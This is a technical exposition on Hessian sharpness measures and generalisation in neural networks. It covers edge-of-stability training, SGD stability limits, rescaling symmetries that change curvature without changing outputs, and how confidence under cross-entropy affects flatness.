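Whoever computes this bound chooses the prior, the noise and the region. Doubling r has the same effect as quadrupling α, so two networks with equal traces can have very different bounds. Zhang, Li and Ju measured a trace of 4,128 for a network that they fine-tuned on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD). If α is 4,128 and C is 1, the square-root term is 0.30 for r = 1 and 0.91 for r = 3.

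The measured trace also differs from the theorem's α, which is the largest trace for any single example, seen or unseen, at any weights in the region. The difference may be large. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) tested a related family of bounds and found that Hessian traces on the whole data distribution were orders of magnitude larger than on the training set. With large batches or small learning rates, the whole-distribution traces also followed the wrong trend, so the bounds that included them did not track the generalisation gap.

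Zhang, Li and Ju also trained networks to have a small trace, by averaging the gradients at w + u and w − u for random noise u. Of the five training methods they compared, this one gave the smallest trace on all six image data sets and the highest test accuracy on five. The exception was Caltech-256, where ordinary SGD reached 80.0% with a trace of 3,674, and their method reached 78.1% with a trace of 2,958. The method changes more than the trace, so the results on the other five data sets don't show that the smaller trace caused the higher accuracy.

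### When positive and negative eigenvalues cancel

Positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the trace but not in the Frobenius norm. At the origin of the two-weight network, the eigenvalues 2 and −2 give a trace of zero, the same as for a perfectly flat loss, but a Frobenius norm of √8 ≈ 2.83. In the ImageNet network of Ghorbani and colleagues, the positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancelled. A small trace can therefore mean either that all the curvature is small or that large curvatures cancel. A small Frobenius norm means that all the curvature is small, because no eigenvalue can exceed the norm in absolute value.

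Negative eigenvalues can cancel positive ones in the trace but not in the Frobenius norm, which is a good reason to prefer the Frobenius norm for networks that have not fitted their training data. When the fit is perfect, there is no cancellation for the usual losses, because the Hessian equals its Gauss-Newton term, which has no negative eigenvalues. However, the Frobenius norm counts downward curvature the same as equally strong upward curvature, although only upward curvature makes the loss sharp in the usual sense. The trace of the Gauss-Newton term avoids both problems but leaves out the rest of the Hessian.

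### Gradient descent and the edge of stability

A different argument for these numbers comes from the optimiser. Gradient descent with learning rate η diverges along any eigenvector whose curvature exceeds 2/η, because each step then overshoots the minimum by more than the last. It can therefore stay only at minima with

λ_max ≤ 2/η.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a quadratic whose eigenvalues are 20 and 1. With η = 0.09, the limit 2/η is 22.2, and each step multiplies the distance from the minimum along the steep direction by 0.8. With η = 0.11, the limit is 18.2, and each step multiplies that distance by 1.2.

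In real networks, this limit matters because λ_max tends to rise during training, which Cohen and colleagues call progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps so small that stability played no role, λ_max rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. They don't know why this happens. Progressive sharpening was weaker in wider or shallower networks and on easier tasks.

With larger steps, λ_max rises only until it reaches 2/η. Cohen and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with learning rate η = 0.01, and λ_max rose to 2/η = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. λ_max stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss kept falling, with many short rises. They call this the edge of stability. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 during another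 run, λ_max immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit of 300.

If the loss were quadratic, gradient descent would diverge once λ_max exceeded 2/η, so higher-order terms must explain why it doesn't. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability* (Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to the cubic term. When the weights oscillate widely, this term pushes them towards lower curvature, λ_max drops below 2/η, and the oscillation dies down.

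The limit on λ_max also depends on momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the next one. Cohen and colleagues derive limits of (2 + 2β)/η for Polyak momentum and (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) for Nesterov momentum. For β = 0.9 these are 3.8/η and about 1.36/η, so the type of momentum alone could make λ_max differ almost threefold between two networks trained with the same learning rate. With cross-entropy loss, λ_max usually falls again late in training, because the loss's curvature shrinks as the predictions become more confident.

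### SGD and the Frobenius norm

The stability limit for gradient descent involves only λ_max. SGD adds noise from the choice of batch, and this noise can destabilise a minimum through the combined effect of all its steep directions. Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, derive a limit on the Frobenius norm for SGD.

They consider a network with one output that fits its training data exactly, with half the squared error as the loss. Near such a minimum, they approximate the network by a linear function of its weights. If w is the displacement from the minimum, the loss is L(w) = ½ w·Hw. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the gradients of single training examples, so that the gradient noise for a batch of B examples has covariance Σ/B. The alignment between noise and curvature is

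μ(w) = Tr(ΣH) / (2L(w)‖H‖_F²),

and μ₀ is a positive constant that μ(w) never falls below.

The loss gradient for one example is its error times the gradient of the output. If the errors are unrelated to the output gradients and the full gradient is small, Σ is approximately 2L(w)·H, which gives μ = 1. The noise is then strongest in the directions of highest curvature and vanishes as the loss goes to zero. Wu and colleagues prove that μ is at least 1 for linear networks with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. In a convolutional network, they measured that μ fell only from about 1.05 to 1.0 as the number of weights grew more than a hundredfold.

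The proof follows a single step of SGD:

1. The step changes w to w − η(Hw + ξ), where ξ is the gradient noise.
2. Because ξ averages to zero, the average new loss is the loss after a noiseless step plus (η²/2B)·Tr(HΣ).
3. The loss after a noiseless step cannot be negative, and by the definition of μ₀ the second part is at least (μ₀η²‖H‖_F²/B)·L(w).
4. If μ₀η²‖H‖_F²/B is greater than 1, the average loss grows by at least this factor at every step, and SGD leaves the minimum exponentially fast.

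SGD can therefore stay only at minima with

‖H‖_F ≤ √(B/μ₀)/η.

For η = 0.1, B = 100 and μ₀ = 1, the Frobenius norm can be at most 100. The limit λ_max ≤ 2/η also applies to SGD and is 20 here. A minimum with 25 eigenvalues of 20 and the rest zero has a Frobenius norm of exactly 100, so with fewer eigenvalues of that size, the limit on λ_max is stricter. But the limit on the Frobenius norm doesn't depend on the size of the network. For a network with n weights, the limit on λ_max alone would allow a Frobenius norm of up to 20√n, which is 20,000 for a million weights.

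In experiments by Wu and colleagues, the Frobenius norm stayed almost constant as the networks grew, but the trace increased considerably. This happens when the same Frobenius norm is spread over more directions. For example, 100 eigenvalues of 1 and 400 eigenvalues of 0.5 both have a Frobenius norm of 10, but their traces are 100 and 200. On CIFAR-10, the theoretical limit was close to the measured value for some networks, including VGG-16 and VGG-19, and even closer for small batches.

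The Frobenius norm appears in this limit because the noise is stronger in directions of higher curvature. Wu and colleagues calculate that if noise with the same total variance were equally strong in all directions, the limit would apply to the trace instead, as Tr(H) ≤ √(nB)/η, and would grow with the size of the network.

The proof drops the noiseless part of the step, so its condition is necessary but not sufficient. *Momentum in large-batch training* (2026) gives an exact condition for SGD on a quadratic loss with noisy labels. SGD is stable if and only if

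η < 2B/((B + 1)λ_max) and Σᵢ ηλᵢ/(2B − (B + 1)ηλᵢ) < 1.

Each term of the sum is at least ηλᵢ/(2B), so SGD can be stable only if the trace is below 2B/η. Each term is also at least (ηλᵢ)²/B, which gives Wu, Wang and Su's limit with μ₀ = 1. For the earlier spectrum, with ten eigenvalues of 10 and a million of 0.001, and η = 0.1, the sum is 0.60 when B = 100, so SGD is stable. When B = 50 the sum is 1.20, and SGD is unstable even though the Frobenius norm of 31.6 is far below its limit of 70.7. The million small eigenvalues contribute 1.0 of the 1.20. Stability can therefore depend on the trace as well as the Frobenius norm, so it does not establish the Frobenius norm as the right measure.

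### Label noise and the trace

In Wu and colleagues' setting, the gradient noise disappears at a perfect fit. Label-noise SGD maintains it by adding fresh noise to the training labels at every step. For a model with one output and a loss of half the squared error, each example's gradient at a perfect fit is then the label noise times the gradient of the output, up to sign. If the label noise has variance s², the squared length of this gradient averages s²Tr(H).

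In *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) use a result from several earlier papers: with a small learning rate η, SGD behaves approximately as if it minimised the loss plus η/4 times the average squared length of the batch gradient. For label noise and batches of size B, this extra term is ηs²Tr(H)/(4B) when the model fits the data perfectly. Among the minima that fit the data, label-noise SGD therefore drifts towards those with a small trace.

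In the two-weight network, the trace is about 32.1 at (4, ¼) and 4 at (1, 1), the smallest value on that branch of the hyperbola. Label noise would move the weights from the first point towards the second, reducing the trace by a factor of eight without changing any predictions.

### Does a minimum that SGD can reach generalise?

The stability results limit where an optimiser can stop, but we need a separate argument to conclude that flat minima generalise better. Cohen and colleagues state that they do not claim any connection between λ_max and generalisation, and Wu and colleagues list the connection between the Frobenius norm and generalisation as an open question.

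*Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) examines the missing step for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional ball. It proves that for all networks with λ_max ≤ 2/η, the generalisation gap goes to zero as the number of examples N grows, so flatness does help. But the paper's upper limit on the gap shrinks only like N^(−1/(2d+2)), and it proves that no rate better than N^(−2/(d+1)) is possible in the hardest cases. For d = 10, halving the upper limit takes about four million times as many examples, and halving the gap in the hardest cases takes at least 45 times as many. For networks with small weights, such as those trained with weight decay, 16 times as many examples are enough to halve the upper limit in any dimension.

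Flat networks can overfit in this setting because a hidden unit that is active for only a few training examples adds little to the average curvature, even if its weights are large. In a high-dimensional ball, there are many directions in which a unit can isolate a few examples. In one experiment, Liang, Qiao and colleagues trained a network of 2,048 units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With η = 0.9, λ_max hovered around 2.2, but each unit was active on at most 10% of the data and the mean squared error was 1.105. With weight decay and a smaller learning rate, the error was 0.055. (The text calls these training errors, but they only make sense as errors against the noise-free function. The noise had variance 1, so a training error of 0.055 would mean that the network with weight decay had fitted the noise.)

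How much the limit on λ_max helps depends on the data. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, prove that if the inputs lie in a few m-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the generalisation rate depends on m rather than the dimension of the whole space. But if the inputs lie on the surface of a sphere, some networks can fit every training example perfectly, whatever the labels, while satisfying λ_max ≤ 2/η, so this limit alone gives no guarantee about performance on new data.

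SGD also does not always move towards flat minima. Xu and colleagues solve a model in which the network is a product of weight matrices, with no activation functions, and the labels contain noise. As in the two-weight network, infinitely many minima give the same outputs but have different traces. SGD with a small learning rate settles at the same trace from any starting point. This trace is the smallest possible only if the label noise is equally strong in every output and uncorrelated between outputs.

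This is because SGD reduces the gradient noise, which differs from the trace when there are several outputs. The trace counts the squared gradients of all outputs equally, while the gradient noise multiplies each output's squared gradient by the variance of its label noise. SGD can therefore reduce the gradient noise by making the noisy outputs less sensitive to the network's weights and the cleaner outputs more sensitive. With a single output there is only one variance, so the gradient noise is proportional to the trace, which is why label-noise SGD favoured a small trace in the calculation above.

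Suppose a very deep network of this kind has two inputs and two outputs, and the noise in one output has s times the standard deviation of the noise in the other. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the true function is the identity, the formula of Xu and colleagues gives a trace (1 + s)²/(4s) times the smallest possible trace. This ratio is 1 for equal noise, about 3 for s = 10 and about 25 for s = 100. Xu and colleagues found the same trend in small nonlinear networks and transformers. Switching from SGD to full-batch gradient descent in a linear network stopped the sharpening, which supports the explanation. The theory covers only small learning rates, so it does not explain the edge of stability.

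### Optimisers that measure steps differently

λ_max is the right stability limit only for optimisers that measure the length of a step in the ordinary way, as the square root of the sum of squares. Islamov and colleagues replace this length with an arbitrary norm and define the generalised sharpness as the largest value of d·Hd over all steps d of length 1 in that norm. With the ordinary length, this is λ_max. If the length of a step is its largest single entry, the corresponding optimiser changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), λ_max is 4, but the generalised sharpness is 8, from the step (1, 1). It is never below the trace, which is the average of d·Hd over random vectors of +1 and −1.

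In experiments with full-batch training, Islamov and colleagues found that the generalised sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near or slightly above it, while λ_max remained well below. The same happened with spectral gradient descent, the basis of the optimiser Muon. They could only estimate the generalised sharpness for these norms, because computing it exactly is too hard in general. For quadratic losses, they prove that training converges if the generalised sharpness is below 2/η, but they prove divergence above 2/η only from particular starting points.

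Two networks trained with different optimisers can therefore have very different values of λ_max just because the optimisers limit different quantities. That difference alone is not evidence about which network generalises better.

### A network in which the data decide

A diagonal linear network is simple enough to show directly what each number measures. It predicts x·β from an input x, where each coefficient is a product of two weights, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Andriushchenko and colleagues use it to compare the trace with λ_max. Let X be the matrix of training inputs and assume that XᵀX is the identity. With half the sum of squared errors as the loss and a perfect fit, the Hessian splits into one 2 × 2 block for each coefficient, with rows

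(vᵢ², uᵢvᵢ) and (uᵢvᵢ, uᵢ²).

The eigenvalues of this block are uᵢ² + vᵢ² and 0, so the trace of H is Σ(uᵢ² + vᵢ²) and λ_max is the largest uᵢ² + vᵢ². Both can change if we double uᵢ and halve vᵢ, although βᵢ stays the same.

To remove this dependence, measure a change in uᵢ in units of √(|uᵢ|/|vᵢ|) and a change in vᵢ in units of √(|vᵢ|/|uᵢ|). (The paper prints these two factors the other way round, which would not give its result.) The rescaled block has the rows

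(|βᵢ|, βᵢ) and (βᵢ, |βᵢ|),

with eigenvalues 2|βᵢ| and 0. The three numbers then depend only on the coefficients:

- Half the rescaled trace is Σ|βᵢ|, the ℓ1 norm of β.
- Half the rescaled λ_max is the largest |βᵢ|, the ℓ∞ norm.
- Half the rescaled Frobenius norm is √(Σβᵢ²), the ordinary length of β, or ℓ2 norm. (Andriushchenko and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from the same eigenvalues.)

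Compare a sparse predictor, in which most coefficients are zero, with a dense one:

| Predictor β | Half the trace | Half the Frobenius norm | Half of λ_max |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 2 | 1 | ½ |

The sparse predictor is flatter as measured by the trace, the dense one is flatter as measured by λ_max, and the two are equally flat as measured by the Frobenius norm. The better surrogate depends on whether the true signal is sparse or dense, which we can't tell from the Hessian. If the signal is sparse, a small ℓ1 norm is a good sign and the trace is the better surrogate. If it is dense, with coefficients of similar size, λ_max is better.

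The assumption about XᵀX leaves only one β that fits the data perfectly, so the calculation is only a guide to the case in which many predictors fit. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested that case by training 200 diagonal networks with 200 coefficients each, on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. Half the rescaled trace was close to the ℓ1 norm. The rescaled trace had a Kendall rank correlation of about 0.8 with the test loss, higher than the trace without rescaling. The rescaled λ_max ranked the networks in nearly the opposite order from the rescaled trace.

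## Can the measures be changed without changing the network?

In any network with ReLU units, rescaling the weights can change the measures without changing the network's outputs. A ReLU unit keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so relu(αz) = α·relu(z) for every positive α. If we multiply one layer's weights and biases by α and divide the next layer's weights by α, every output stays the same. Dinh and colleagues proved that this rescaling can make λ_max as large as we like without changing the test loss.

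### Two weights

Take the network w₂·relu(w₁x), one training example with x = y = 1, and half the squared error as the loss:

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₂·relu(w₁) − 1)².

For positive w₁, this is half the loss of the earlier two-weight network, so every curvature is half as large. At a perfect fit, the Hessian has rows (w₂², w₁w₂) and (w₁w₂, w₁²). Its only nonzero eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂², so λ_max, the trace and the Frobenius norm all equal that value.

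At (1, 1) all three measures are 2. Rescaling with α = 10 gives (10, 0.1), where they are 100.01, and at (1000, 0.001) they are about a million. The network computes the same function, relu(x), at all three points. No rescaling can bring the measures below 2, because w₁² + w₂² is never less than 2w₁w₂, and rescaling keeps w₁w₂ at 1.

### The proof

Write W₁ and W₂ for the weights of two adjacent layers. The loss satisfies L(W₁, W₂) = L(αW₁, W₂/α). When we differentiate both sides, each derivative with respect to a weight in W₁ brings out a factor α on the right, and each derivative with respect to a weight in W₂ brings out 1/α. Moving these factors to the left gives the gradient and Hessian at the rescaled point:

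g → Dg and H → DHD.

D is a diagonal matrix with 1/α for every weight in W₁ and α for every weight in W₂. The rescaling therefore divides the curvatures within W₁ by α², multiplies those within W₂ by α², and leaves the mixed entries unchanged. In the example, setting α = 10 changes the rows from (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (0.01, 1) and (1, 100).

Suppose that the network is at a minimum where H is not zero, and pick any number M.

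1. H has no negative eigenvalues at a minimum, so its trace is positive and at least one diagonal entry h is positive.
2. The rescaling turns h into h/α² if its weight is in W₁, and into α²h if it is in W₂.
3. Each diagonal entry is the curvature along one weight's axis, so λ_max is at least as large as every diagonal entry.
4. λ_max therefore exceeds M if α is below √(h/M) in one case, or above √(M/h) in the other.

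The trace and the Frobenius norm are never smaller than λ_max when no eigenvalue is negative, so they exceed M too.

Rescaling can also change a measure that ignores a few steep directions. In a deeper network, we can divide every layer except the smallest by β and multiply the smallest by a power of β that restores the outputs. Dinh and colleagues prove that this can push at least r − n_min eigenvalues above any bound, where r is the rank of H and n_min is the number of weights in the smallest layer. If the rank is 100,000 and the smallest layer has 2,000 weights, that is at least 98,000 eigenvalues.

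The older definition measures flatness by the size of the region around a minimum where the error is nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues show that this region has infinite volume around every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, so all minima count as equally flat under this definition. In the two-weight network, the region is a strip around the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. The strip narrows as w₁ grows, but too slowly for its area to be finite.

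Rescaling the weights can raise λ_max without limit, but it can't lower it below a certain minimum. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest possible λ_max for networks without activation functions. For ordinary squared error, if the best linear predictor has length 1 and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, both bounds equal twice the number of layers. The smallest possible λ_max is then 4 for a network with two layers and 20 for one with ten, although both networks compute the same function.

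### Which rescalings do current architectures allow?

Andriushchenko and colleagues list several for residual networks and vision transformers. The table adds changes that move the weights but leave the measures alone.

| Change | Are the outputs the same? | Effect on the three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the weights into a ReLU unit by α, divide the weights out of it by α | Yes | No upper limit, but a floor |
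| Multiply the weights before a normalisation layer by α | Yes | No upper limit; large α shrinks these weights' part of H towards zero |
| Multiply a normalisation layer's own gain and offset by α, divide the next layer's weights by α | Yes, also with a ReLU in between | No upper limit, but a floor |
| Multiply the query matrix in attention by α, divide the key matrix by α | Yes | No upper limit, but a floor |
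| Multiply the layer before a GELU by α, divide the layer after it by α | Only roughly | They change, but so does the function |
| Add the same constant to all the biases before a softmax | Yes | None |
| Reorder the hidden units | Yes | None |

Multiplying the weights before any normalisation layer by α leaves the network's output unchanged, because the layer cancels the factor. The gradient with respect to those weights is divided by α and their curvature by α², so α = 100 makes this part of the Hessian ten thousand times smaller. Batch normalisation cancels α in training mode, but in evaluation mode its stored averages have to be rescaled as well.

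Attention weights can be transformed by a whole matrix rather than a single factor. Attention compares two positions in a text or image using scores that depend on the query and key matrices only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W_Q by W_QA⁻¹ and W_K by W_KAᵀ leaves that product the same. (Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow fewer matrices, but still allow a plain factor α.) The value and output matrices have the same freedom. In *Hide & Seek*, Da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that, in an attention layer with four d × d matrices, the two choices of A make 2d² of the 4d² weights redundant. In attention with several heads, each head has its own symmetries, which Wang and Wang (2026) use in *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* to describe the space of functionally distinct models. The sharpness measures stay the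 same if A is a rotation, which only rotates the Hessian's eigenvectors, but they change if A stretches some directions more than others.

With GELU, the cancellation is imperfect. For an input of 1, GELU gives 0.84, but doubling the input and halving the result gives 0.98. The proof therefore doesn't cover layers that use GELU, though a transformer with GELU can still be rescaled exactly in its attention and normalisation layers.

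### Symmetries and changes of coordinates

All these symmetries move the weights to another point on the same loss surface. Dinh and colleagues also consider changing the surface itself. If a program stores numbers η and computes the weights as w = g(η), the Hessian with respect to η at a minimum is JᵀHJ, where J is the matrix of first derivatives of g. For example, a single weight with loss ½(w − 1)² has curvature 1, but if the program stores η = w/10, the curvature with respect to η is 100.

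Expressing the weights in different coordinates can change the measures without changing the network. Weight normalisation does this in practice by storing a weight vector as a length and a separate direction. The measures can change in this way even for models without any symmetry, such as linear regression. A nonlinear change of coordinates can also stretch the loss surface more around one minimum than around another, and so reverse which of them is sharper.

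Using the same coordinates for every network makes a comparison well defined, but it doesn't justify the choice of coordinates. Da Silva and colleagues cite a more general remedy from earlier work, which transforms the measure of step length together with the coordinates. Neither removes the symmetries, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have different curvatures in the same coordinates.

### What does this rule out?

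No upper limit on a plain Hessian measure can be necessary for a ReLU network to generalise well. For any threshold M, a minimum that generalises well and has a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled to give a network with the same outputs and a λ_max above M. The same argument works for the trace and the Frobenius norm.

The argument doesn't rule out a threshold below which all ReLU networks generalise well, because the floor prevents us from making every badly generalising network look flat. But if a measure covers only the weights before normalisation layers, we can make any minimum as flat as we like, including one that generalises badly, so no positive threshold guarantees good generalisation.

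The theorem also does not establish how often training produces badly scaled networks. Sharpness could still correlate with the generalisation gap among trained networks, even though rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing the function it computes. Whether it does depends on how much the scaling varies between the networks being compared.

### If gradients change too, why does gradient descent work?

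Granziol objects that rescaling changes gradients as well as Hessians. For a product of three weights, w₁w₂w₃, multiplying w₂ by α and dividing w₃ by α makes the gradient grow without limit and turn towards the w₃ axis as α increases. Yet gradient descent finds good networks, and nobody rescales the weights during training. Granziol concludes that the theorem is not a strong argument against using Hessian measures in practice and that their value must be judged by experiment.

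This is right about the theorem, but gradient descent does suffer from bad scaling. In the two-weight network at (2, 1), the output is 2 and the gradient is (1, 2). A step with learning rate 0.1 moves the weights to (1.9, 0.8) and improves the output to 1.52. At (20, 0.1) the output is also 2, but the gradient is (0.1, 20). A step with the same learning rate moves the weights to (19.99, −1.9) and changes the output to about −38. Gradient descent works because people start it from sensibly scaled weights and choose a suitable learning rate.

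It also uses the gradient for a different purpose, to find a step that lowers the loss of one network, whereas a sharpness measure has to give comparable values for two networks. Granziol's reply is compatible with sharpness predicting generalisation among networks trained in the same way, but it doesn't justify comparing the sharpness of networks whose training left them at different scales.

### Does training balance the layers?

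Rescaling leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient has no component along the curve that rescaling traces out. The same is true of every continuous symmetry of the loss. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) tested this in a small attention model, using rotations of the weight matrices that leave the attention scores unchanged. The share of the gradient along these rotations was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, compared with 0.35 for random tensors. Rescaled networks would still be only a theoretical worry if training always led to similar scales, but the loss itself doesn't push training towards any particular scale.

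In *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, Du, Hu and Lee (2018) study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They prove that at every ReLU or linear unit, the squared length of the incoming weights minus that of the outgoing weights stays constant throughout training. Starting from small weights therefore produces nearly balanced layers, but an imbalance at the start never goes away. In the two-weight network, let c = w₁² − w₂² at the start. Since w₁w₂ = 1 at the end, all three measures finish at √(c² + 4), which is 2.0025 for c = 0.1 and about 10.2 for c = 10.

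Real training takes finite steps, which do reduce the imbalance. If the network's error is e, one step multiplies w₁² − w₂² by exactly 1 − η²e². With η = 0.1, the imbalance halves in about 280 steps if the error is 0.5, but takes almost 700,000 if the error is 0.01. The imbalance therefore nearly stops shrinking once the network fits its data, unless noise keeps the errors from vanishing. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) shows that the noise in SGD drives such weights towards one ratio, while adding random noise to gradient descent makes them drift apart.

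Weight decay also balances layers, because for a given product of their lengths, the sum of squares is smallest when the lengths are equal. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) show in *Neural Mechanics* that with decay strength γ and learning rate η, the initial imbalance is multiplied by e^(−2γηk) after k steps, although differences between the layers' gradients keep adding to it. Their full formula matched a VGG-16 network almost perfectly. For η = 0.1, the initial imbalance halves in about 35,000 steps if γ is 10⁻⁴, but in about 7,000 if γ is 5 × 10⁻⁴. Two training runs can therefore end with different balances only because their weight decay differs.

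SGD noise and weight decay also lead to different balances between layers. According to *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), SGD without weight decay settles where the gradient noise is balanced between layers, and their weights may have different norms there. The balance affects the Hessian's eigenvalues, as in a network with 100 uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, one linear hidden unit with incoming weights w₁ (now a vector) and one outgoing weight w₂. If the fit is perfect, the loss is half the squared error and ‖w₁‖·|w₂| = 1, the Hessian has 99 eigenvalues of w₂², one of ‖w₁‖² + w₂² and one of zero.

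| Scaling of the same function | ‖w₁‖² | w₂² | λ_max | Trace | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lengths, favoured by weight decay | 1 | 1 | 2 | 101 | 10.1 |
| In between | 3.16 | 0.316 | 3.5 | 34.8 | 4.7 |
| Equal gradient noise, favoured by SGD | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 20 | 10.1 |

The last row assumes that the remaining errors are unrelated to the inputs. Each measure is smallest at a different scaling. Rescaling from equal lengths to equal noise multiplies λ_max by five, divides the trace by five and leaves the Frobenius norm unchanged.

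Weights before a normalisation layer can be rescaled without a compensating change in another layer. Kunin and colleagues show that each gradient step lengthens these weights, because the gradient is perpendicular to them, while weight decay shortens them. The two effects cancel when 2γ‖w‖² = η‖g‖², where η is the learning rate and γ is the weight decay coefficient. Since ‖g‖ is proportional to 1/‖w‖, the squared length settles in proportion to √(η/γ), and the curvature, which is proportional to 1/‖w‖², settles in proportion to √(γ/η). Quadrupling the weight decay therefore doubles this part of the Hessian, even if the weights point in the same direction.

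Marion and Chizat trained ten-layer linear networks in an experiment where only scaling could differ between solutions. They used 50 examples with five inputs, for which only one predictor minimises the loss, so all successful runs learned the same function. Small initial weights gave a λ_max near its minimum of about 20, whatever the learning rate. With larger initial weights, λ_max rose until it reached 2/η, which is 400 for a learning rate η of 0.005. Initialisation and learning rate alone could change λ_max about twentyfold without affecting generalisation.

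Another experiment used 15 examples with 20 inputs, where many predictors fit the data. Sharper networks did have larger generalisation gaps here, and a tenfold increase in λ_max went with a gap about 2.6 times as large. Sharpness can therefore correlate with the generalisation gap despite the symmetry. But learning rate and initial scale varied between these runs, and both affect the network's sharpness and which predictor it learns.

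Balancing during training makes comparisons more credible when networks have the same initialisation, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay and training length. But studies of generalisation often vary these settings.

### Balancing before measuring

We can instead rescale each trained network to a standard form before computing its Hessian, as Bisla and colleagues did. If the weights of two adjacent layers contribute T₁ and T₂ to the trace, rescaling by α changes their total contribution to T₁/α² + α²T₂. The minimum is 2√(T₁T₂), at α² = √(T₁/T₂). For example, if T₁ = 1,600 and T₂ = 100, the best α is 2, which lowers the total from 1,700 to 800. Minimising from any other rescaling of the same two layers also gives 800, so this method removes differences caused by the layers' relative scaling, whichever optimiser produced them.

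*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one scaling factor per layer is not enough, because every hidden unit has its own. Suppose two units have incoming and outgoing weights (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10). The layers are balanced, with squared lengths of 100.01 each. If the only training input is x = 1, the fit is perfect and the loss is half the squared error, the Hessian trace is 200.02. Rescaling each unit to make its incoming and outgoing weights equal reduces the trace to 4.

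The standard form must also suit the measure. Equalising the lengths of the weights is simple, and *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) proves that in the models it studies this gives the smallest weights that represent a given function. But in the example with 100 inputs, equal lengths minimise λ_max and leave the trace at five times its minimum. A study that reports several measures would need to balance each network separately for each measure, or use one standard form for all of them and accept that it suits some better than others.

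For attention, balancing means choosing a matrix A, rather than a single number, for each pair of weight matrices. Weights before a normalisation layer have no flattest version, so their length has to be fixed by convention, for instance at 1. Balancing can therefore make differently trained networks of the same architecture comparable, but only with respect to the symmetries it covers. It does not remove differences in output scale, which under cross-entropy change the curvature without changing the predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid balancing by using adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's perturbation to that weight's size.

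## Why can the sharper of two networks generalise better?

Rescaling a network's layers changes its curvature without changing its outputs. Training can also change the curvature by making a network more or less confident, and with the usual classification losses the more confident of two networks is often the flatter one. This matters differently for three claims about sharpness:

- Correlation: flatter networks tend to generalise better.
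- Cause: making a network flatter, with nothing else changed, makes it generalise better.
- Usefulness as a training penalty: methods that aim for flat minima produce better networks, whether or not flatness is the reason.

### The confidence effect

In a two-class classifier, let z be the output in favour of the correct class. The decision is correct when z is positive. The cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−z)), and its second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p), where p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The second derivative is 0.197 at z = 1 and 0.0066 at z = 5, although the decision is the same.

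Larger outputs usually require larger weights, which also make the outputs more sensitive to each weight. But Granziol points out that this sensitivity grows only like a power of the weights, while p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, so the Hessian should shrink as the loss approaches zero.

The two-weight network, with one training input of 1 and output z = w₁w₂, shows both effects. If every test input is also 1 but 10% of the test examples have the opposite label, the loss on those examples is log(1 + e^z). This is z more than the loss on the others, so the generalisation gap is 0.1z.

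| Weights | Output z | p(1 − p) | λ_max | Test accuracy | Test loss minus training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 | 90% | 0.1 |
| (2.24, 2.24) | 5 | 0.0066 | 0.060 | 90% | 0.5 |
| (3.16, 3.16) | 10 | 0.000045 | 0.0009 | 90% | 1.0 |

The last network is about 300 times as flat as the first but no more accurate. Its generalisation gap in loss is ten times as large, because its predictions on the relabelled examples are wrong with high confidence. The correlation a study finds between sharpness and generalisation can therefore depend on whether it measures generalisation by accuracy or by loss.

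Balancing the layers doesn't remove this effect, because the three networks have different outputs. The effect doesn't occur with squared error, whose second derivative with respect to the output is constant.

### Weight decay can raise sharpness and accuracy together

Weight decay tends to keep a classifier's weights and outputs small, and therefore its curvature high. In 2020, Granziol tested this with logistic regression, a network without hidden layers. Granziol trained the 7,850-weight model for 1,000 passes through 45,000 MNIST digits and measured its accuracy on another 5,000.

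| Weight decay | Accuracy on held-out digits | λ_max | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.48% | 12.26 | 104 |
| 0.0001 | 94.00% | 14.17 | 120 |
| 0.0005 | 94.08% | 15.84 | 134 |

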